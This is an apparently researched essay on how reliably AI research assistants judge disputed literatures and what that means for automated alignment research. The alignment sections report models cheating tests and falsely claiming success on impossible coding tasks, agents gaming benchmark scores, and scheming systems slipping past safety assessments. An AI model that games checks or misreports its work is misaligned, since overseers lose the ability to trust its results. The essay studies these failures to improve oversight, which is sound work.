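More replications wouldn't settle a dispute like the one over cuprates, where physicists disagree about what repeatable results mean. For such disputes, the most useful training examples would be experiments for which rival theories had predicted different outcomes. Gong and colleagues mention a promising precedent, BrainGPT, a small model that predicted the results of studies better than neuroscientists did after its developers trained it further on neuroscience papers. To use this approach in a dispute, researchers would have to train a model only on papers from before each decisive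 experiment, then ask it which theory's prediction would hold. Most disputes have probably produced too few such experiments to train a model, but a few dozen would be enough for a rough test of one.

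## Why repeated runs give different reports

A model may judge research well on average and still reach different verdicts on the same question. Run-to-run instability means differences in a system's answers, findings or citations when it gets the same query again. Most readers see only one report, so they can't tell whether a second run would reach the same conclusion.

Running the assistant again produces a second report from the same model, with the same training and usually the same search engine. If the two reports agree, that is more like one expert giving the same answer twice than two experts agreeing.

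### How small differences grow

Zhai and colleagues trace the variation to three kinds of decision the agent makes in the research loop described earlier: what to query, how to summarize, and which findings to accept. Language models pick their words partly at random, so any of these decisions can differ between runs.

Later steps inherit the differences. Suppose one run's first search on 5-HTTLPR returns the 2003 paper and another's returns the failed replications. The two runs will probably write different second queries, and they could end up with different reports even if the agent made no further random choices. Zhai and colleagues divide the variation accordingly:

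variation after a step = variation inherited from earlier steps + new variation from the query, the summary and the inference

To measure variation in findings or citations, they compare the runs in pairs:

overlap of two runs = items in both ÷ √(items in the first × items in the second)

variation = 1 − average overlap across all pairs

This overlap is the cosine similarity of the two lists. If one list has four findings, the other has nine, and they share three, the overlap is 3 ÷ √(4 × 9) = 0.5, so the variation is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Variation ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common.

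For final answers, variation is the share of pairs of runs that give different answers. If the answer is that the gene variant has no effect in seven of ten runs and that it has an effect in the other three, 21 of the 45 possible pairs differ, so the variation is 0.47.

Low variation in findings doesn't guarantee that runs will reach the same verdict, because the measure treats all findings as equally important. If one run reports 100 findings and another reports 99 of them, the variation is only 0.005. But the missing finding could be the 2019 tests of depression genes, and a report without them might reach the opposite conclusion.

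### Early steps and inference

Zhai and colleagues found the main sources of variation by adding randomness to one part of an agent at a time. They did this by changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word. They raised the temperature for one kind of decision at one step, kept it at zero everywhere else, and ran the agent ten times on each of 20 questions. The search service always returned the same results for the same query.

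The table averages the results over the three kinds of decision and two temperatures.

| Step with added randomness | Variation in answers | Variation in findings | Variation in citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Second | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Third | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

Randomness at the first step had the largest effect because every later step built on it. Randomness in inference also mattered more than randomness in queries or summaries, but by less. Across all conditions, including some with randomness at all three steps, findings varied by an average of 0.81 when inference was random, compared with 0.74 for queries and 0.72 for summaries.

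Findings varied more than citations overall (0.76 compared with 0.44). The agent often returned to the same pages in different runs but drew different findings from them. This matters for judging expertise because an agent decides which of two conflicting papers to believe when it draws conclusions from what it has read. Some of the variation is probably harmless, since each report contained around 90 small factual claims and two runs can include different background facts without disagreeing.

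### Making the runs more alike

Setting the temperature to zero, the obvious remedy, did not stop answers from varying when the researchers used a larger model through a commercial service. Two runs gave different answers 70% of the time at zero temperature and 62% at the normal setting. Such services process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can slightly change the calculations.

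Zhai and colleagues had more success with two changes to the agent. First, they made it keep its notes and reasoning in a fixed format, with separate lists for established facts, open questions, contradictions or uncertainties, and what to search for next. Second, they had it propose several sets of queries in the early steps and use only the queries common to all the sets. They tested the changes on 20 harder questions, with ten runs each.

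| Version of the agent | Correct answers | Variation in answers | Variation in findings | Variation in citations | Average variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24% | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Common queries only | 32% | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Fixed format only | 36% | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Both | 36% | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Together, the changes reduced variation from 0.69 to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, or by about 32%. The paper describes this as a 22% reduction, but the 22 comes from the absolute drop of 0.22.

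Making the runs more consistent did not reduce accuracy, which rose from 24% to 36%. The fixed format alone produced the whole gain. Adding the query rule made the runs more alike but no more accurate. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 20 questions.

The fixed format looks well suited to disputed literatures because it makes the agent write down contradictions it might otherwise drop. The query rule is riskier. If most sets of queries cover the association between 5-HTTLPR and depression and only one includes a query about failed replications, the rule discards the query that would have found the strongest criticism. The runs would then agree more because they had all missed that criticism.

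### Steady citations in one study, unsteady in another

In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) found the opposite pattern, with citations much less stable than content. They gave Google's deep research agent the same open-ended cybersecurity prompt ten times on one day in April 2026, then compared which web addresses the reports cited and which entities they named, such as companies, hacking groups and software products.

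The Jaccard overlap between two reports is the number of items that appear in both divided by the number of distinct items across the two. The median was 0.12 for entities and just over 0.01 for citations. A typical report named 162 entities and cited 79 addresses, so two typical reports would share about 35 entities but only one or two addresses.

Even when two reports named the same entity, they seldom cited the same page for it. The median pair of reports shared four combinations of entity and source out of 678. For most kinds of entity, the number of different ones named across all runs was still rising steadily after the tenth report. Hacking groups and countries were exceptions, probably because there are fewer well-known ones.

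The two studies measured overlap differently, but a rough conversion makes their results comparable. For two lists of equal length, a cosine overlap of c corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of c ÷ (2 − c).

| | Zhai and colleagues | Pykälä and Kaski |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 20 questions with known answers | One open-ended prompt |
| Search | Same results for the same query | Live web |
| Sources cited per report | 6 or 7 | 79 |
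| Jaccard overlap of content | About 0.14 (findings) | 0.12 (entities) |
| Jaccard overlap of citations | About 0.39 | Just over 0.01 |

On this common scale, the content varied about equally in both studies, and nearly all of the difference is in the citations. A question with one right answer may have only a few relevant pages, which a fixed search service keeps returning, whereas an open-ended question about cybersecurity has thousands of usable pages, many of which repeat the same facts. Pykälä and Kaski also counted two web addresses as different even if they led to the same document, so their figure overstates how much the evidence changed.

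Comparing the papers cited instead of the web addresses gives intermediate levels of overlap. In *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, Romanov and Niederer (2025) ran three commercial deep research tools three times each, asking them to find research articles on a technique for prompting language models. The average Jaccard overlap between reference lists was 31% for ChatGPT, 23% for Claude and 9% for Gemini. An overlap of 31% means two lists of equal length share nearly half their entries. Only three of the 157 papers cited appeared in all nine reports.

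Removing search is another way to test how much it contributes to the variation between runs. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) had models sort the papers from 72 published surveys into a hierarchy of topics, then compared the results with the experts' hierarchies in those surveys. In one version the models received the papers, and in the other, deep research agents had to find them first. Scores for how well each paper's place in the hierarchy matched the experts' varied across three runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.43 percentage points when the papers were fixed and up to 2.14 points with live search.

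This suggests that live search adds much of the variation, but the contrast is probably exaggerated. When the papers were fixed, every model scored close to 28%, about what a hierarchy with no organisation would get, so the scores had little room to vary. The scores are also averages over 72 surveys, and two runs can get the same average with quite different hierarchies.

Reports that cite different papers are a minor problem if they reach the same verdict. Two reports on 5-HTTLPR might each cite three different failed replications, and both could correctly conclude that the evidence for an effect is weak. A reader checking whether an assistant's judgement is stable should compare its verdicts before its reference lists.

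### The same data, different verdicts

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, compared agents' verdicts on a task that had a known right answer and involved no search. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight series that might help predict them. It could write and run its own analyses, and then had to say whether its forecasts would beat a simple average of past returns. In some simulations one of the series carried a weak signal, and in the rest none did.

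Repeated runs of the three commercial agents usually agreed. When Liu ran 40 of the datasets three times each, two runs on the same dataset disagreed 12% to 20% of the time. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model, was far less consistent. All three of its runs agreed on only 45% of the repeated datasets without a signal and 15% of those with one.

But the commercial agents' verdicts were often wrong, and one sentence about earlier research changed them substantially. In a separate experiment, Liu added a sentence saying either that prior research indicated a genuine signal or that prediction was very unlikely to work. The last three columns of the table show how often each agent then said its forecasts would win.

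| Agent | Two runs disagree | False alarms with no signal | Sceptical sentence | No sentence | Optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 34% | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15% | 16% | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 20% | 44% | 34% | 68% | 87% |

A standard regression test, corrected for trying several predictors, gave false alarms on 8% of the datasets without a signal.

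Whether Opus raised a false alarm depended mostly on the dataset, not on random variation between runs. If Opus had a 34% chance of a false alarm on every run, regardless of the dataset, three runs would agree only about a third of the time. On the 20 repeated datasets without a signal, they agreed 80% of the time. Unless those datasets were unusually easy, some of them must have produced false alarms on nearly every run. This is probably because random data often contain convincing coincidences, which stay the same each time Opus analyzes the dataset. In 41 of 80 datasets without a signal, at least one series would have passed an ordinary significance test.

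Repeated runs also can't reveal the effect of the added sentence, because every run includes it. Someone who asks an assistant how 5-HTTLPR causes depression, instead of whether it does, might get ten reports that agree with each other and accept that it does. An agent may reasonably give some weight to earlier research, but the added sentence gave no evidence for its claim about that research, and replacing the sceptical version with the optimistic one moved the verdicts by 29 to 53 percentage points.

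Liu told the agents to predict success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no signal at the usual 5% level, after accounting for every analysis they had tried. This explicit standard reduced false alarms to between 0% and 3%, but the agents also missed more real signals, so it largely replaced one systematic error with another. On datasets with the strongest signal in this experiment, Opus's detection rate fell from 74% to 45%, and Sol's from 59% to 6%.

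### Insights that only some runs have

Variation between runs can be useful when a good idea is hard to find. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 hours to improve published machine-learning models for scientific problems. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 four times on each of six problems. The table shows the percentage improvement over the published model for three of these problems.

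| Problem | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the activity of DNA sequences | 6.1 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Recognising features in images of Mars | 46.4 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 44.3 |
| Calculating power flow in electricity grids | 64.4 | 65.3 | 32.5 | 29.4 |

Every run produced the first two improvements, which came from standard engineering, such as switching to a stronger existing model. The largest improvement on the power-grid problem depended on a less obvious change to what the model was trained to minimise, and only two of the four runs produced it. This was the only one of the six problems where the gain depended on such an insight, so we would need more examples to tell whether runs usually agree on standard techniques and differ on less obvious ones. That pattern is plausible because standard techniques are more common in training data than new ideas.

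Judging a disputed literature can also depend on an insight, for example that two camps mean different things by "stress". If each run has a 50% chance of producing the insight, at least one of four runs will produce it 94% of the time, but three or more will only 31% of the time. A reader who keeps only the points found in most of the reports will usually miss it.

Zhong and colleagues could identify the best run by its score on data the agent had never seen. An unsettled field has no such score, so somebody has to read the unusual report and check its argument. That can still be worthwhile, because checking that two camps define a word differently is often easier than noticing it.

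### What pooling can fix

The usual response to unstable answers is to run the system several times and combine the results. How much this helps depends on what kind of error the runs make. If each run gives a number, such as the probability that a claim is true, and the runs are independent of each other, then

expected squared error of the average = bias² + variance ÷ number of runs

Variance measures how much the runs scatter around their long-run average. Bias is the distance between that average and the right answer, and more runs do not remove it.

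Suppose the evidence justifies a 20% probability that a gene variant affects depression, but an assistant's runs average 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A single run's expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, or 0.4² + 0.04 = 0.20. Averaging ten runs reduces this to 0.164, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.16. The ten-run average would look much more reliable than a single report, but its expected error would be almost as large.

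Majority voting can make the answer less reliable. If each run has a 60% chance of being wrong on a yes-or-no question, most runs will probably be wrong, and adding runs makes this more likely.

| Number of runs | Majority wrong if each run errs 60% of the time | Majority wrong if each run errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

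A good average score can hide this problem. Suppose a test has 70 settled questions, on which each run errs 20% of the time, and 30 disputed ones, on which it errs 70% of the time. A single run gets 35 questions wrong on average, 21 of them disputed. Taking the majority answer from 11 runs reduces the total to fewer than 29, but increases the number of disputed questions answered wrongly to almost 28.

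Romanov and Niederer saw both effects in a small test that required models to spot an inconsistency. They ran each of nine models five times and took its majority verdict, which was right for six models. ChatGPT-5.3 Instant succeeded in two of its five runs, so the vote turned an occasional success into a failure. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash failed in all five, so a reader who relied on consistency would have trusted them most.

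Repeated runs are still an easy way to discover that a verdict is fragile. To find the source of the disagreement, a user can have the agent judge one fixed set of papers several times, then let it search afresh each time. If the verdict changes only with fresh searches, the search needs improvement. If it changes even when the papers stay the same, the agent is weighing them inconsistently.

To look for systematic errors, a tester has to change something that shouldn't affect the answer. They could rephrase the question so that it assumes the opposite conclusion, swap the journal names, or remove repeated reports of one study. A verdict that stays the same after all these changes can still be wrong, but it is less likely to depend on wording, prestige or repetition.

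### Errors that different models share

Using several different models should remove some errors that repeated runs of one model cannot. With the same number of runs for each model, the formula becomes

expected squared error = shared bias² + variance between models ÷ number of models + variance between runs ÷ total number of runs

Suppose the models share a bias of 30 percentage points, and the standard deviation is 20 points both between models and between runs of one model. The average of ten runs of one model has an expected squared error of 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.004 = 0.134. Averaging two runs from each of five models reduces it to 0.09 + 0.008 + 0.004 = 0.102. Most of the error remains because it comes from the shared bias.

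Real models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to two large sets of multiple-choice questions. In one set, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

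Some of this agreement arises because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than chance. Models can also agree because the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, a 2024 analysis of 37 models, found 160 questions that all of them got wrong. On one question every model gave the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. Some of these questions were flawed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a fairer baseline for each pair of models, which is how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question.

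The figures from Kim and colleagues also don't transfer directly to scientific disputes. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. We would then need to know how often they are wrong about the same questions, which the 60% and 42% figures don't measure.

Models can also agree with each other more than people do when no single answer is right. Zhang and colleagues had two graduate students independently organise the papers from ten of their surveys. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is a perfect match, the students' groupings matched each other at 23%, while those of different models matched at 46%. Two students are a very small sample, and a shared way of sorting papers isn't necessarily a mistake. But the result suggests that asking several models may produce less variety of opinion than asking a few people.

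The models' searches overlap much less. In the test by Romanov and Niederer, about 87% of the cited papers appeared in only one company's reports. Using tools from several companies is therefore a good way to find more of the literature, even if their models would judge it similarly.

Having a second model review an assistant's report is a limited check, because the reviewer is least likely to notice the errors it would have made itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader marked wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, which gave weaker models too much credit. The effect was strongest for models from the same company as the grader.

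## What this means for automated alignment research

Errors that models share are especially dangerous when AI systems both do the research and check it. AI developers may eventually use them this way in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. Agents would read the literature, choose promising methods, run experiments and tell people what the results mean.

Misreading the literature can do more harm when a task has no score. An agent that trusts the wrong paper about how to train a model will usually find out, because it can train the model and see that the score doesn't improve, but it has no such test for a paper about whether a model is safe.

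### Tasks with a score

Weak-to-strong supervision has a score. A weak AI model, the teacher, labels examples and makes many mistakes. The task is to train a stronger model, the student, on these labels without passing on the mistakes. The teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The score is:

performance gap recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (student's best result − teacher's result)

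The student does best when trained on the correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student reaches 75% with the teacher's labels and 80% with correct ones, the method has recovered three quarters of the gap between 60% and 80%.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents in April 2026. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap on the task of choosing the better of two chatbot answers. After five more days, the agents had recovered 97%. They cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

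The agents' methods were less reliable outside the setting in which they were developed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, where it still recovered twice as much as the human method. Their second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the result improved by only half a point, which could easily be chance. They tested only one method and scored it in a simple way, so this doesn't show that such methods fail at scale. But the agents tended to exploit quirks of the small models and datasets they started with.

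Each agent began with a different, loosely worded direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. In a comparison run without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two people did.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten familiar problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). The agents had to find training methods that reduced each problem in small open models without making the models much less capable.

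In this experiment, four "librarian" agents searched the web and read papers at the start of a project. One covered general safety training, another methods for the specific problem, a third the problem's causes and how to measure it, and the last recent related work. They wrote an entry for each method they found, explaining the idea, when it should help and how to reproduce it. The template for these entries apparently didn't cover how strong the evidence was or whether anyone else had repeated the result.

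Five research agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and its colleagues' results, searched the web again, ranked a few candidate methods and tried the top one. A separate program tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated the share of the gap the method had closed between the original model's result and a perfect result. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 64% of one gap and 4% of the other would score √(0.64 × 0.04), or 16%, while the ordinary average is 34%. If a method failed to improve the result on one benchmark, its overall score was zero, regardless of its results on the others.

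The agents mostly chose what the literature favoured. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute these choices to the dominant literature. But a method can be popular because it works, and the agents may have learned their preferences in training. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much the librarians' survey mattered.

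The agents did use the scores to correct some of their first choices. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, they began mostly by having the model imitate good answers, then switched to preference optimisation when it scored higher.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers then tried selected methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the methods still worked.

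For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which results are compared. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

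Thirty runs in which agents started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which agents chose their own direction. When an agent can make 150 attempts and an evaluator scores each one, it apparently gains little from an expert's opinion about where to begin.

This only works if the score measures the right thing. When agents worked on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes) with a single benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third, widening the gap by 11.9%. In both the April and August experiments, researchers also disqualified some entries for gaming the score.

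### Tasks without a score

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when there is no good score. It examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps study the next. The work leads to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the system, which then helps assess its successor.

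Bowkis and colleagues assume that the research agents are not scheming either. They argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong, because it depends on judgements that people make poorly and can't easily check. Researchers can't safely put a system in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply. They also have to choose which research directions deserve effort and decide how much a large set of related results proves.

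Combining results from different papers is difficult because the results often share assumptions. Suppose ten papers each report that a system passed a safety test. A safe system always passes, and a scheming one passes half the time. Starting from even odds, ten independent passes leave a 0.1% chance that the system is scheming. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests depend on a mistaken theory of how models behave, in which case a scheming system would pass every one. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and further papers that depend on the same theory can't bring it below 9%.

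These numbers are invented, but they show how an assessment can be wrong even if every paper reports its result accurately. Individual papers can also be wrong in similar ways. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of research, agents trained on their approval will learn to make the same mistakes.

Human researchers make systematic errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why an agent's errors may be harder to spot. Training rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Copies of the same model are likely to repeat each other's errors across many papers, and they can write more papers than people have time to check.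 Eventually, agents' arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

When developers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of its attempts. People can catch many such errors fairly easily. The prediction that future errors will be harder to catch rests on an argument, and nobody has measured it. The point about training seems strongest, because it requires only that reviewers have consistent blind spots.

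Science usually recovers from its errors because later experiments expose them. This works well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake. Developers might avoid this by learning from weaker systems, whose failures do less damage. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, but doubt that methods tested on these models will work on superhuman ones. Correcting errors through iteration therefore depends on serious ones appearing while they are still survivable.

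The plan is partly inspired by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2025 that developers could train AI agents to do alignment research and then hand the problem to them. He was responding to alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, who worry that if people can't tell good alignment research from bad, training agents on human judgements of it will produce work that is convincing but wrong.

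Clymer responds that developers could train agents to reason carefully on questions with checkable answers, then test whether they stay careful on harder ones. The agents then wouldn't have to learn from people's verdicts on alignment research. If they were as capable and trustworthy as the best human researchers, developers would lose little by handing the work over to them, and the agents could do much more of it than people can.

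This is a good reply to the claim that AI can't learn to do better research than its teachers can recognise, but it leaves open whether careful reasoning will carry over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't measure this directly without a way to grade the uncheckable work. In their example, an agent is trained to predict the results of honesty tests. If the tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn about the tests instead. The Ibis0 experiment is also a reason for caution, because the trained classifier lost nearly all its advantage at picking out true hypotheses when tested on a new area of biology.

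### An illustration: what single neurons mean

A current dispute in alignment research illustrates how an assistant's way of weighing sources could matter, though nobody has tested assistants on it.

The dispute is about neurons, the simple units of a neural network. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a network, partly in the hope of detecting deception or hidden goals. This would be much easier if each neuron had one recognisable function. But early work found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one that reacted to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron to represent several concepts. Many researchers therefore train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

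In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original examples, some of which he had helped to find. He estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

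An assistant that summarised the field by its most frequent claims would probably report that neurons mix unrelated concepts. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) presents this as a major obstacle to understanding networks. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), a forum post published a month after Cammarata's essay, starts from the same premise. Both build on the claim without testing it first, much as computer scientists built on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

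An assistant that summarised by prestige could side with either Cammarata or his critics. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron turns out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding". *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, objected that researchers can still explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models. But Cammarata also has a strong reputation, and some of the newer work supporting him comes from Anthropic.

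An assistant that summarised by evidence would start with results that don't depend on Cammarata. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) had already reported that neurons give as sparse a description of a model as sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also found neurons easy to describe, but the assistant should give it less separate weight because Cammarata co-wrote it.

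It would also notice that these studies measure different things. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds "John" to the output for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. The neuron seems to have two unrelated functions if we look at what activates it, but only one if we look at what it adds. Part of the dispute may therefore be about what researchers mean by a neuron's function.

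Some evidence also counts against the optimistic view. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Goodfire's figures on how few neurons a model needs came from a single model. In tests of 23 models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or part of a word, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

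Neurons in modern language models appear to be much easier to interpret than most of the older literature assumes. How much easier depends on the measure, and these results don't show that someone who reads the neurons can find everything a model is doing.

### From a misread literature to a safety assessment

Suppose a team of agents is looking for hidden goals in a new AI system. An assistant reads the literature, counts papers and reports that single neurons are uninterpretable. So the agents build all their detection tools from sparse autoencoders and never examine the neurons directly.

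An experiment could correct the mistaken belief that neurons are useless, but agents that hold this belief have little reason to run one. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Agents that ran this comparison would learn that neurons are worth using for some purposes.

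The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose excitement over Cammarata's essay leads the assistant to report that networks are already easy to read. The agents inspect the neurons, find none that seems to represent deception, and conclude that the system is probably safe. But a model could deceive people through a combination of neurons that each look harmless. If ten papers then apply the same method to different parts of the system, an assessment that treats their results as independent evidence will be far too confident.

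Researchers can test such a method by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and checking whether the method finds it. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that researchers had altered. Safety assessments should not use a method that fails this kind of test. Passing is weaker evidence, because a goal that develops during ordinary training may look different from one that researchers planted.

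Researchers have measured only some of the steps by which a misreading could reach an assessment:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| An assistant gives too much weight to repeated or prestigious claims | Measured, but not on alignment literature |
| Agents converge on the methods that the literature favours | Measured; the literature's role in causing it is inferred |
| Agents switch methods when another one scores higher | Measured on two of the ten problems in August |
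| Without a score, a wrong choice of direction persists | Inferred |
| Shared assumptions make a safety assessment overconfident | Inferred |

Human teams also make large bets on research directions. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing networks and towards work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason was the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models. No single experiment could have shown whether this was the right choice, and agents that steer research will face similar decisions.

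### Checks that developers could use

Blind expert review is the most direct check on an assistant's judgement. Specialists would grade its reports without knowing which system or person wrote them. In a dispute like the one over neurons, the reviewers should come from both sides, and each should say which missing result would most change the conclusion. The method is slow, and experts often disagree, as the two reviewers of the Spanish plume syntheses did. Reviewers may also miss the errors that training on human approval fails to remove. Developers should therefore save expert time for the decisions that matter most, such as the choice of research direction and the assumptions that support a safety assessment.

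Source tracing takes less work, and agents can do much of it. They would trace each important claim back to the experiment behind it and record which results share data, authors or assumptions. For example, Anthropic wrote in its public summary of the April experiment that the researchers had tried the agents' most effective method, which had recovered 97% of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4. In the full report, Wen and colleagues say they tried a different method, which had recovered 78%. An agent that read only the summary would conclude that the best method had shown no clear benefit in production, although the researchers don't report trying it there.

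Tracing is less help with assumptions nobody has written down. Two papers that use the same interpretability tool are easy to link, but if an entire field shares a mistaken idea of how models behave, no citation will reveal it.

Developers can also repeat a literature review several times to see whether its conclusion is stable, though repetition can't expose an error that every run makes. Starting the runs from different positions should be more informative. One agent could start by assuming that neurons are interpretable and another that they aren't, and each would have to look for the best evidence against its own side. But the variety may not last. When Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas about jailbreaks, the extra diversity disappeared within about 20 methods. It may be better to keep the agents from reading each other's work until each has written its conclusions,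 although sharing results seemed to help on the scored tasks.

The most informative check is probably to mix in questions whose answers the developer already knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's training data ended. The agent would see only the earlier literature and judge which side was right or which experiment to run next. They also suggest using tasks that a specialist can grade easily but a non-specialist can't, to test whether a checking procedure helps people without that expertise.

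An assistant could score well by counting papers if the majority view was right in most of the test questions. A developer could avoid this by picking, for example, 20 past disputes in which the majority was right in 10. An assistant that always sided with the majority would get 10 right, and one that guessed would get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time. An assistant that was right 80% of the time would get at least 15 right in about four attempts out of five. Twenty questions are enough to separate a good judge from a guesser fairly well, but too few to distinguish between two good judges.

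These tests share a weakness with Clymer's proposal. They can use only past disputes that somebody found a way to settle, and the disputes that matter most for a safety assessment may be harder. A high score is therefore only moderate evidence that an assistant can choose research directions well, though a low score is a strong reason not to let it choose them.

Developers could also build a track record for each assistant on questions that are still open. For example, they could ask it how likely a method based on neurons is to beat one based on sparse autoencoders at finding planted behaviours in next year's models. They would store the answers with the date and grade them once someone has run the comparison.
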